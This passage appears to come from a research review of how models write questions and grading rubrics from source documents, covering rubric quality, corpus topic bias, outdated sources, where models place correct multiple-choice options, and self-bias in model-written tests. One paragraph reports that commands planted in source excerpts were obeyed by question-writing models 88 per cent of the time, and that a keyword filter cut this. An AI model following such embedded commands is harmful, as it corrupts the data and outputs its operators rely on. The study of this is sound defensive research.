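| Average | 47.4 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 49.7 | **52.7** |

Rubric training scored highest on six of the seven tests and third on MMLU-Pro. Its 95 per cent confidence interval overlapped the next best method's on all of those six except HealthBench and IFEval. On HumanEval+, for instance, its interval runs from 27 to 42, which includes every other method's score. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

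A second experiment compared four kinds of reward on the same ARES questions. It gives a better idea of what the rubrics contributed:

| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of 7 tests | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES rubrics | 41.5 | 38.2 | **54.9** | **52.7** | 52.3 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 46.0 | **39.2** | 45.7 | 51.8 | **52.8** |
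| Judge's overall impression | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Comparison with the reference answer | **50.1** | 37.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 | 52.2 |

On HealthBench the ARES rubrics came last, nearly nine points behind a simple comparison with the reference answer. On WritingBench they came third. They lead the overall average only because of IFEval, which tests instructions about things like length and format. Without IFEval, a general rubric with criteria like accuracy and clarity does slightly better. Li and colleagues suggest that rubrics written for each question suit tasks whose requirements vary by question. That is plausible, but their prompt focuses on facts and concepts from the document, so it isn't obvious why the rubrics would help with instructions about format.

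The medical results also conflict with those of Gunjal and colleagues, who found that rubrics written for each question did better on HealthBench than both a general rubric and a comparison with reference answers. The two studies used different questions, judges and ways of combining the criteria, and neither tested which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

Li and colleagues mention that rubrics may carry biases from the documents or from the models that write them, but they did not repeat the training with rubrics from any synthesiser other than Gemini. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares synthesisers, using rubrics based on evidence that a model finds through repeated searches. Training on GPT-5's rubrics particularly improved the breadth of answers to research questions, while training on Gemini's gave more even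 results across research and reasoning tests. Each synthesiser did its own searching, so the evidence behind the rubrics also differed.

### The trade-off in co-generation

Writing everything in one pass makes the rubric fit the answer. The synthesiser has the relevant facts in front of it, and it won't ask one thing in the question and grade another. But whatever it leaves out of the answer will probably be missing from the rubric too, and a detail that happens to be in the document can become a requirement. Take an invented passage:

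> On 14 April the growers at Lindow ran sprinklers over their apple blossom all night. Water gives off heat as it freezes, so while new ice kept forming, the buds stayed close to 0 °C even as the air fell to −4 °C. The sprinklers delivered 3 millimetres of water an hour. Growers in the next valley switched theirs off at three in the morning and lost most of their crop.

The synthesiser writes the question "How does spraying apple trees with water protect the blossom from frost, and how should a grower do it?", along with three criteria. Two answers get these verdicts:

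| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that water gives off heat as it freezes | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Tells the grower to keep spraying for as long as the frost lasts | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| States that the sprinklers should deliver 3 millimetres an hour | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **13** | **17** |

Anyone who knows how the method works can meet the criterion about heat, but the criterion about 3 millimetres tests recall of the passage, because the figure describes one orchard on one night. Answer A explains that the right amount depends on how cold and windy it is, and warns that evaporation in a dry wind can cool wet buds and make the damage worse. This warning is useful, but it earns no points because the passage doesn't mention wind, so the rubric doesn't either.

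If A and B are the only answers in the group, their advantages are −1 and +1. These values would not change if the recall criterion were worth 1 point instead of 4. A minor criterion can therefore determine what the policy learns when answers do equally well on the main points.

A recall criterion that every answer fails has no such effect. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked about safe testosterone levels in men. A model made the question more specific by asking for the upper limit in a certain 2018 guideline, and the rubric required the exact figure and the guideline's name. None of the rubric's six criteria separated the four sampled answers. The researchers then had a model turn the original question into a case about a powerlifter with an unusually high test result. This time 10 of the 13 criteria separated the answers, including one about ruling out natural causes.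 Across the dataset, grounding the questions in key points from model answers and setting them in a scenario cut the share of criteria that check specific facts from 67 to 38 per cent and raised the share that check steps of reasoning from 6 to 25 per cent. The study used no documents, but the same approach should help with a document-based question whenever the document's facts can be put into a scenario.

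Bhattarai and colleagues tried to avoid recall questions by calling for deep understanding in the prompt. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, write about 100,000 questions with rubrics from a collection of scientific and technical documents. Each criterion also lists expected keywords, which could bring the document's wording back into the grading. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B then judged the answers with access to the source passage. Having the passage lets the judge notice when a criterion misstates it, but in the orchard example it would not help the judge notice the missing warning about wind, because the passage omits that too.

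After training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 71.7 per cent on new questions from the same pipeline, up from 26.1. Fine-tuning on answers from the same documents reached 41.8 per cent. The same judge was used in training and in this test, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences. On GPQA, an outside test of difficult science questions, the score rose from 25.2 to 33.9 per cent. Each question has four options, so the starting score was no better than guessing. These results all come from one training run.

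Trying out a rubric on sample answers can reveal some of its gaps. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model write an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric. A reviewing model then reads only the question and that answer and lists what is missing, and the pipeline turns the relevant omissions into new criteria. Because the reviewer doesn't see the rubric or any reference answer, it could list points that they also leave out. The correlation between the resulting rubrics' rankings of answers and those from expert-written rubrics was 9 per cent higher than the best competing method achieved.

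Finding criteria that shouldn't be there is harder. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that model-written rubrics contain more unnecessary criteria than human ones. Tkachenko and colleagues compare how often answers from a stronger and a weaker model meet each criterion, and remove the criterion if the weaker model meets it more often by over 10 percentage points. If neither model mentions 3 millimetres an hour, the difference is zero and the criterion requiring that figure stays.

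## What the source corpus puts into the data

A synthesiser writes only about what its documents contain, so it can copy every fact correctly and still produce lopsided training data. If a gardening corpus has nine pages on roses for every page on vegetables, most of the questions will be about roses, and the policy will get little practice with vegetables. The few rubrics on vegetables will reward whatever the few vegetable pages recommend.

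### Topics

Li and colleagues sorted the ARES items into ten domains:

| Domain | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 18,878 | 18.5% |
| Technology and engineering | 18,321 | 18.0% |
| Medicine and health | 13,974 | 13.7% |
| Travel and lifestyle | 12,767 | 12.5% |
| Commerce and economics | 12,439 | 12.2% |
| Natural science | 10,154 | 10.0% |
| Education | 8,822 | 8.7% |
| Other | 3,931 | 3.9% |
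| Coding | 1,631 | 1.6% |
| Mathematics | 930 | 0.9% |

Social science has about 20 times as many items as mathematics and nearly 12 times as many as coding. With eight sampled answers per question, the policy gets feedback on about 151,000 social science answers and 7,440 mathematics answers in each pass through the data.

Li and colleagues give no topic counts from before filtering, but the filtering may have contributed to the imbalance. Claude was prompted to reject items whose answers were too short or lacked detail, and many mathematics problems have a single number as the answer.

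ARES still scored highest of the five training methods on school mathematics and programming, though its confidence intervals overlapped those of the next best method. The model trained only to predict the source text scored 82 per cent on school mathematics, so the base model probably needed little practice in it. A topic's share of the items alone is therefore a poor guide to test scores.

Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026), in *BioAlchemy*, compared biology questions with an outside standard. They took about 210,000 biology papers from 2020 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and counted the papers' subject headings. GPT-4.1 then assigned the same headings to the biology questions in four training sets. TextbookReasoning comes from university textbooks and NaturalReasoning from web pages. Language models wrote Nemotron-Science-v1 without research papers to work from. BioAlchemy,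 the researchers' own set, comes from research articles. The table gives each heading's percentage of all the headings assigned:

| Heading | PubMed | TextbookReasoning | NaturalReasoning | Nemotron-Science-v1 | BioAlchemy after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 45.3 | 0.6 | 12.1 | 7.4 | 25.0 |
| Genetics | 36.2 | 11.4 | 18.3 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Microbiology | 10.9 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 16.8 |
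| Molecular biology | 1.9 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 40.4 | 6.6 |
| Botany | 0.6 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Zoology | 0.3 | 11.9 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Distance from PubMed | 0 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

The distance is half the sum of the differences across all 21 headings. A distance of 0.71 means that 71 per cent of the heading labels in TextbookReasoning would have to change to match PubMed.

Using research articles did not solve the problem by itself. Before any adjustment, the 345,000 BioAlchemy questions were at a distance of 0.52 from PubMed, slightly further than the questions that models wrote without papers. Access to journals was probably one reason, since half of the questions came from the journals of the American Society for Microbiology. The number of questions per article also varied. Articles from *PLoS Computational Biology* produced about seven questions each on average, while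 those from Semantic Scholar, a general collection, produced fewer than two, so Semantic Scholar supplied 29 per cent of the articles but 11 per cent of the questions. Hsu and colleagues then removed questions on overrepresented topics until the distance fell to 0.21, which left 126,700 questions. They stopped there because errors in GPT-4.1's labels could explain a gap of that size.

PubMed's headings are an odd standard, however, because they put cell biology at 0.12 per cent of the literature and neurobiology at 0.20 per cent. Far more research than that is about cells and nerves, so indexers must use these headings sparingly. GPT-4.1 also found no suitable heading for about two-thirds of the NaturalReasoning questions, which the percentages exclude. The large differences, such as the near absence of computational biology from the textbook questions, are more believable than the exact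 distances.

### Model preferences already in the corpus

Another model has often helped select the web pages that a synthesiser reads. ARES took its web pages from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, two public collections that model-trained classifiers had filtered.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how developers built FineWeb-Edu. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers prompted it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the scores and kept the pages that got at least 3, which removed about 91 per cent of the text. They measured the classifier's accuracy by comparing its scores with more of Llama's, so the result doesn't show whether a teacher would agree with them.

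DCLM's developers trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from text they wanted more of, and kept the 10 per cent of pages that most resembled the wanted text. That text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, according to *DataComp-LM* (2024). *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that OpenHermes is synthetic. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists "Answer:", "assistant." and "AI" among the words that count most in a page's favour. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that many pages such a classifier scores at 0 per cent are well written and informative.

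The reason for this choice was that models trained on the selected pages averaged 41.0 on 22 tests, against 35.7 when the examples of wanted text came from Wikipedia. But it means that a preference for text resembling a chatbot's answers can enter a set of questions before the synthesiser reads any documents. The preference can also spread, since NaturalReasoning drew on DCLM, and SPICE took half of its documents from NaturalReasoning.

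Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured what the two classifiers do to a corpus. They labelled 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and by format, then kept the 30 billion that each classifier scored highest. The percentages below show some of the changes:

| Kind of page | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Topic** | | | |
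| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| **Format** | | | |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Before filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, this corpus had nearly twice as much text on sport as on science and technology. Afterwards, it had ten times as much on science and technology as on sport. The published collections used other cut-offs, so their exact proportions will differ.

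The format of a page affects the criteria as well as the questions. An encyclopedia article on back pain lists causes and treatments, and a synthesiser can turn each into a criterion. A comment section is more likely to contain people's accounts of which exercises they gave up and why, which could lead to a criterion about choosing a routine the patient will keep up. ARES filters out some of this material with a prompt that excludes opinion pieces without a factual basis and calls for clear standards such as numbers, dates, definitions or procedures. Li and colleagues don't report their items by format, so the size of this effect on the rubrics is unknown.

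Style can also change a page's score when the information stays the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a Qwen model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the content. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 per cent of the pages went from failing to passing. The rewriting may have accidentally changed some of the content, so these figures only approximate the effect of style.

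The two researchers also asked master's students to rate 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. These were pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller. Still, the result suggests that part of the problem lies in Llama's original scores and not just in the classifier trained on them.

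### Dates, languages and places

Advice stays on the web long after experts change their minds. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of babies at high risk of allergies to withhold peanuts until the age of three. US guidelines reversed this in 2017, after a trial found that eating peanuts early prevented most peanut allergies in such babies. A synthesiser given a page from 2003 might write the question "When should a baby at high risk of allergies first eat peanuts?" Its rubric might give 8 points for advising parents to wait until the age of three and deduct 6 for recommending peanuts in the first year. The rubric would then penalise the current advice, even though the synthesiser reported the page accurately.

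Old pages may also get extra weight. FineWeb combines 96 crawls, which are snapshots of the web taken at different times. Its developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because removing them everywhere had left worse text in an older crawl. A page that has stayed online unchanged for ten years can therefore appear dozens of times. ARES used only a tiny sample of its source collections, and a page with 30 copies is about 30 times as likely to enter such a sample as a page with one, even if duplicates are removed from the sample afterwards.

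New information can be missing from the corpus altogether. The version of FineWeb-Edu in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) ends with a crawl from October 2024. Li and colleagues report neither the dates of their documents nor the number of outdated answers. Yifei and colleagues attach the date of the survey article to each question as a knowledge cut-off, which at least lets one judge an answer by what people knew at the time. A developer could put the year in the peanut question or exclude old medical pages.

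A question that leaves out the country causes a similar problem. A synthesiser working from an American page on fire safety might write "What number should I call if my house is on fire?" and require 911 in the criterion. An answer that gives 112, which works across the European Union, would earn no points. The question appears self-contained to a reader in the United States, and a checking model trained mostly on American text might also miss the problem.

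Language models have plenty of English text to learn from. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes how the FineWeb pipeline drops pages that its classifier does not identify as English. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material averaged less than 0.2 per cent. It also describes a test, with questions written from Wikipedia's lists of events in different countries, in which models recalled events in the United States much better than events in France or Brazil. The test measures gaps in what models know. Those gaps probably come from the models' training text, but this is unproven. Training on questions from a corpus with the same gaps would do little to close them.

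Filters can widen these gaps. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages popular with Reddit users tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters were trained on different text, so their regional effects could differ. *AboutMe* (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to study whose pages survive English-language filters, and the same method could be used to study these effects.

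Adding other languages may not remove a preference that began in English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the FineWeb-Edu scoring prompt for other languages, adding only information about the language. The prompt awards a point for concepts relevant to school curricula but doesn't specify which country's. Llama could therefore judge pages from many countries by one country's idea of a good school text.

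### Errors and unpublished findings

If a source document contains a false statement, a model that follows the document faithfully will turn that statement into a false requirement, and checking the answer against the same document can't reveal the error. The first ARES prompt requires documents to be factually accurate, but Gemini has to judge their accuracy from what it learned in training.

The filter can also remove corrections more often than the errors they correct. Suppose 40 pages state a myth as fact and 4 pages explain why it is wrong. If each page becomes one item, 91 per cent of the items reward the myth. The ARES prompt also excludes documents with disputed facts, and a page that explains a controversy is more likely to fail that test than one that ignores it. If all 40 myth pages pass but only 1 of the 4 corrections does, the share rises to 98 per cent.

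Retracted research raises the same difficulty. A journal usually announces a retraction in a separate notice, and copies of the paper elsewhere may carry no warning. A synthesiser that processes one document at a time will get the claim without the notice. The notice contains few facts about the subject, so it would make a poor source for a question. Li and colleagues give no count of items that depend on false or withdrawn claims. Hsu and colleagues do not mention removing retracted papers when they describe how they built the BioAlchemy corpus. Developers who use research papers could check them against a list of retractions before writing any questions, but there is no such list for ordinary web pages.

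Other findings never reach the corpus because nobody publishes them. Suppose ten teams test a food supplement, nine find no effect, and only the tenth publishes. A synthesiser can then write "How does this supplement improve sleep?" and reward answers that explain the effect, while staying completely faithful to the only paper available. Using accepted papers as examples of good research plans has the same weakness, because rejected and abandoned plans are missing. Matching topics to the published literature, as Hsu and colleagues did, can't reveal this bias because the published literature has it too.

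Yifei and colleagues deliberately selected the sources for *RESEARCHQA* by searching the 20 most cited journals and conferences in each field for titles with terms such as "survey" or "meta-analysis". They found 615,000 candidates but could download the full text of only 134,000, of which 54,000 were real survey articles. The resulting questions include about 7,500 on health, 362 on the humanities and 55 on economics. Health researchers publish a great deal, but the search terms probably also account for some of the difference, because health researchers use words like "meta-analysis" in titles far more often than historians do.

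### What documents add

A synthesiser that writes from memory also has biases, and they are harder to inspect. In Nemotron-Science-v1, 75 per cent of the biology headings are genetics or molecular biology. PubMed is also highly concentrated under these headings. In TextbookReasoning and NaturalReasoning, whose questions come from textbooks and web pages, the two most common headings account for only about 30 per cent. These questions are much more varied but further from PubMed, so a developer may have to choose between variety and a close match to the literature.

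Documents also supply details that a model may remember wrongly. When Yifei and colleagues' model wrote rubrics without the survey articles, the rubrics sometimes required papers that do not exist. In SPICE, training with documents gave better results than training without them.

Li and colleagues plot the ARES questions and those used by Gunjal and colleagues on a map that places similar questions close together. The ARES questions spread over a much larger area, but this is weaker evidence because Gunjal and colleagues used only questions about medicine and science.

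The practical advantage of source documents is that people can count them and check their dates, whereas nobody can list what a model has learned in the same way. A developer who finds that a corpus contains little on farming in Brazil can add more.

### Restoring the balance

Suppose a corpus has 50,000 documents on chemistry and 50,000 on cookery, and the synthesiser writes one item from each document that passes the filter. The four factors then give:

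| Topic | Share of corpus | Passes filter | Items per document | Passes validation | Product | Items | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 36,000 | 71% |
| Cookery | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 15,000 | 29% |

The developer could discard 21,000 chemistry items, leaving 15,000 on each topic. Starting with about 29,400 chemistry documents and 70,600 cookery documents wastes less, because the same total of 100,000 documents then yields about 21,200 items on each topic. This requires a trial run to measure the pass rates, and enough extra cookery documents.

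Equal numbers of pages per topic don't guarantee a fair selection within each topic. The filter is most likely to pass cookery pages that give exact temperatures and times, and it may reject a page on seasoning soup by taste. Putting more cookery pages through the same filter mostly adds more temperatures and times. Wettig and colleagues found evidence of such selection in web text. Even after they fixed the proportions of topics and formats, models trained on pages chosen by the classifiers averaged about 56, compared with 54.6 for models trained on random pages. The classifiers must therefore also have changed which pages were chosen within each category.

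Their results show that reweighting can help. Adjusting the topics and formats raised the average score with the FineWeb-Edu classifier from 54.2 to 56.2. But the best proportions depended on the test. The recommended share of science and technology was 26 per cent for MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 2 per cent for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. A developer therefore has to decide what the model is for before calling a corpus balanced. These experiments trained models to predict web text, so applying the results to questions and rubrics is an inference.

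Hsu and colleagues tested reweighting on questions, with short answers that a program could check. They had to decide what to do about rare topics, because a close match to PubMed leaves almost no questions on some of them. Their solution was to raise the number of papers on each topic to a power *α* between 0 and 1:

target share of topic *k* ∝ (number of papers on *k*)^*α*

PubMed has 95,179 papers on computational biology and 1,273 on botany, a ratio of 75 to 1. With *α* = 0.5, the ratio falls to 8.6 to 1. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on four versions of the data:

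| Training data | Questions | Average of 5 biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 33.7 |
| *α* = 1.0, closest match to PubMed | 60,000 | 41.8 |
| *α* = 0.7 | 60,000 | 39.4 |
| *α* = 0.5 | 50,000 | 40.4 |
| *α* = 0.3, most even | 60,000 | 39.8 |

The version that most closely matched PubMed did best, scoring 8 points above the original model. But no run used the questions in their original proportions, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from adjusting the topics. The differences between the four versions are also sensitive to individual answers. One of the five tests has only 19 questions, and a single extra correct answer on it accounts for about 1.1 points of the 1.4-point difference between the first and third versions.

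Two other results cast doubt on the importance of matching topics. Models trained to imitate written answers averaged 36.3 with TextbookReasoning and 36.2 with BioAlchemy, although the textbook questions were much further from PubMed in topic. The textbook answers came from a stronger model, which may have made up for the difference in topics. Training on 150,000 BioAlchemy questions with *α* = 0.5 reached 42.8, higher than the closest topic match reached with 60,000. A developer with limited time may gain as much from collecting more questions as from perfecting the topic proportions.

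*Stratified sampling* takes a fixed number of items from each group. Yifei and colleagues built their test set this way, taking 50 questions from each of the 75 fields that had enough. This raised the share of economics from about 0.3 to 1.3 per cent, but it left out 19 smaller fields. Health still has more questions than economics because it contains more fields. The validation and training sets came from the remaining questions. Economics had at most 5 left, and the validation set took up to 10 from each field, so the training set probably contains no economics questions. Stratified sampling works well for a test, where 50 questions give a rough score for a field, but it can't supply training questions that the corpus never produced.

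Writing questions for different personas varies the questions but not the corpus. Li and colleagues give the example of a medical article that could lead to separate questions for a doctor, a psychology student and a family caregiver. This should make the questions and their level of detail more varied. However, the prompt defines the persona as the document's intended audience, so a corpus written mostly for students will mostly produce student personas. The answer must also come only from the document, so if the article doesn't mention the cost of treatment, the caregiver's question can't have a reference answer about cost. Li and colleagues report no training run without personas, so their results don't show how much the personas help.

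## What the question-writing model selects and how it favours itself

Even when the corpus is balanced, the synthesiser chooses which parts of each document become questions. A page about a bridge might name the architect at the top and describe a collapse during construction further down. If the synthesiser asks only about the architect, the policy gets no practice answering questions about the collapse.

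### Which passages become questions

*LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, January 2026) describes a login system that asks people questions about their own records. Such a system is easier to attack if most questions come from one part of the file, so Chan and Chan tested how the questions were distributed. They had ChatGPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each write 20 questions on each of three documents, then divided every document into four parts with equal word counts. Both models drew too many questions from the beginnings and ends. Earlier work on summaries had prompted the test. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* that models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 mostly rephrased sentences from the beginning or end of the text they could read.

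In the January test, each model wrote only 60 questions. An even spread would put 15 in each quarter of the document, and chance alone would often produce 12 or 18. Chan and Chan don't count the facts worth asking about in each quarter, and a personal record may have more of them at the top. Newer models may do better. *IntelliAsk* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions about research papers, they drew fairly evenly on later sections, as humans did.

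In a much larger study, *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026), two Qwen models wrote questions, requests for summaries and other prompts about three sources: a machine-learning paper called *Cartridges*, the long clinical documents in LongHealth, and the research papers in QASPER. A Qwen model then marked the passages that supported each answer. Before long, answers rarely drew on new passages. Even after 65,000 prompts, roughly 14 to 25 per cent of the LongHealth text had never supported an answer, while other passages had supported many. Asking for different types of prompt increased the coverage, but the types often led to the same passages.

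Some passages deserve more questions than others, so uneven coverage isn't necessarily a fault. To see whether presentation alone had an effect, the researchers chose an inconspicuous paragraph in each excerpt and put the line "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above it. The share of questions that drew on the paragraph rose from 25.2 to 36.3 per cent, although its content was the same. That line makes a claim about importance, however, so it is more than a change of format. A second experiment avoided this problem by inserting a block of leftover web code with invented names and numbers, of the kind that a careless cleaning program leaves behind. Six models from three companies then wrote questions in three ways, and the table gives the average percentage of questions about the inserted block:

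| Method | *Cartridges* | LongHealth | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 85.3 | 52.6 | 61.8 |
| Four different questions at once | 75.4 | 32.1 | 42.8 |
| One question about a given sentence | 52.9 | 17.4 | 17.5 |

Giving the model a sentence to ask about worked best. Some of the remaining questions may be unavoidable, because a few of the given sentences could lie in the inserted block. Chan and Chan similarly proposed asking an equal number of questions from each part of a document, but they did not report how this changed the distribution. With either remedy, questions will seldom test how two distant parts of a document fit together, because each question is drawn from a single sentence or part.

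A model given a fixed passage can still choose what type of question to write. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) split web pages from FineWeb-Edu into 256-word chunks and had a model write a question about each. The model was asked for complex questions but tended to write simple ones, such as those that only require recognising a name. Long documents add another difficulty. According to *Savaal* (2025), GPT-4o read the whole paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and wrote 20 questions, many of which overlooked key ideas. One was about the benefit of Adam, a standard training algorithm that the paper merely used.

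All of this affects *g*, which in the formula for a training set's make-up is the chance that the synthesiser writes an item of a given kind. Two pages on the same drug can lead to very different questions if one lists the side effects in a table and the other mentions them in the middle of a long paragraph.

Documents can also contain instructions, and the synthesiser may follow them. Alimaskina and colleagues put short commands into the middle of excerpts, such as a demand to refuse or to reply with a fixed phrase. An average of 88 per cent of answers followed the command, across six models and 17 kinds of command. Larger models were sometimes more likely to comply. When the researchers asked for a summary and the excerpt contained a command not to write one, the smallest Qwen model followed that command 26 per cent of the time and the largest 95 per cent. A filter that deleted sentences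 with suspicious keywords reduced the average to 13 per cent and removed almost none of the legitimate text. The filter relies on a list of patterns, so it would probably do worse against commands with unusual wording.

### Where the correct option goes

A model that writes multiple-choice questions must also choose where to put the correct answer. In May 2026, Tang, Duan and Cai (*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*) had ten models write questions with four options. Some questions were about school subjects and had no source text. Each model also wrote 480 questions about 30 BBC news articles. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models put it at D too rarely.

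Reading a document did not solve the problem. The table shows what percentage of the correct answers would have to move to another letter for the four letters to come out even:

| Model | School subjects | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 33.0 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 24.5 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 27.5 | 44.5 |

For most of the ten models, the correct answers were spread more unevenly across the letters in the questions about articles. A policy trained on these questions can raise its reward without learning anything about the news, by learning which letter to pick when it is unsure.

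The correct answer's letter seems to depend on the model's internal activity before it writes any options. Tang and colleagues trained a small classifier on this activity at the end of the question, and it predicted the correct letter better than chance. In one Llama model, they altered the activity to move the correct answer from A to B. This worked in about 22 per cent of cases, compared with 8 to 10 per cent for random alterations of the same strength. Sometimes it also changed the question, as when one about the largest desert became one about the largest continent.

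Asking for a balanced set of answer letters nearly removed the bias in DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini-3-Pro when they wrote about the news articles, but it worked less well with smaller models. Having a program shuffle the options after the model has written them is more reliable. Shuffling takes almost no effort and doesn't change the question, as long as no option says something like "both A and B".

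Several earlier studies cited by Tang and colleagues found that language models also favour certain letters when they answer multiple-choice questions. If a model tends to make B the correct answer when it writes questions and to choose B when it guesses, it will score slightly higher on its own test than it should.

### Measuring self-bias

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, set out to measure how much a model gains on tests it wrote. Raw scores can't show this, because one test may simply be easier than another. They therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

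relative performance = model's score / average score of the reference models

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-written test

Suppose a model scores 84 per cent on its own test, where the reference models average 70. Its relative performance is 84/70 = 1.20. On a harder human-written test, it scores 55 per cent and the reference models average 50, so its relative performance is 55/50 = 1.10. Its self-bias is 1.20 − 1.10 = 0.10. If its relative performance on its own test had also been 1.10, it would have scored 77, so writing the test added 7 points to its score. The other 22 points of the 29-point difference between its two scores come from the difficulty of the tests.

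The measure depends heavily on the human-written test, because a model's prior exposure to that test can hide real self-bias. Suppose the invented model had seen some of the human questions during training and scored 60 instead of 55. Its relative performance on that test would also be 1.20, and its self-bias would appear to be zero. Yuan and colleagues found signs of this in their own data. A statistical test suggested that two of their seven models had seen the mathematics benchmark and four had seen the language benchmark, and these models tended to have low or negative bias scores.

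The seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote their tests from descriptions of the task, without source documents. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues then looked for three causes, changing one part of the test at a time:

- **Wrong labels.** The model answers human-written questions, and its own answers serve as the key. If it makes the same mistake twice, the mistake counts as correct.
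- **Topic.** The model's own questions are reworded, and another party supplies the key. Any remaining advantage should come from what the questions are about.
- **Style.** The model rewords human-written questions, which keep their human key.

| Cause | Mathematics | Share of the sum | Language understanding | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.0921 | 67% | 0.0545 | 80% |
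| Topic | 0.0247 | 18% | 0.0077 | 11% |
| Style | 0.0205 | 15% | 0.0061 | 9% |
| Sum of the three | 0.1373 | 100% | 0.0683 | 100% |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.1032 | | 0.0575 | |

The three parts add up to more than the total self-bias, by a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding, so they must overlap. The percentages are shares of their sum, not of the total self-bias. But wrong labels are clearly the largest cause in both subjects.

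The figure for topic is the least certain. Hiring people to reword and answer so many questions was impractical, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it. Two of the seven models also came from OpenAI, and if o3-mini shares their mistakes, its answer key would favour them. A preference for certain letters could also affect this figure if the options stayed in their original order.

Yuan and colleagues prove that models do better, on average, against their own answer keys than against each other's. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and model A picks the first 90 per cent of the time while model B picks it 60 per cent of the time. If A writes the key and then takes the test, its two answers match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For B the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the average is 0.67. If each model uses the other's key, the probability of a match falls to 0.9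 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The proof doesn't guarantee that every model benefits from its own key, since B would do better with A's.

### Repairing a test with several models

The method that gives the paper its name combines tests from several models. Each model first merges the topic lists proposed by the others into its own. The models then reword one another's questions. To correct the answer key, each model reviews the others' answers to its questions and decides again which one is right.

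Finally, a program draws questions from all the tests to make a single one. It starts by giving each test the same weight and calculates every model's average score. It then checks how closely the scores on each test match these averages, and gives more weight to the tests that match well. It repeats these steps until the weights settle. In mathematics, the repairs had these effects:

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-written test |
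|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With better topics, wording and keys | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Also pooled with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| Also pooled with adjusted weights | 0.014 | 0.939 |

The correlation compares the models' scores on the two tests, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Averaged over three subjects and two ways of writing questions, the full method raised the correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and used about 30 per cent more tokens. The original self-bias differs from the earlier 0.103 because this experiment used a larger group of reference models.

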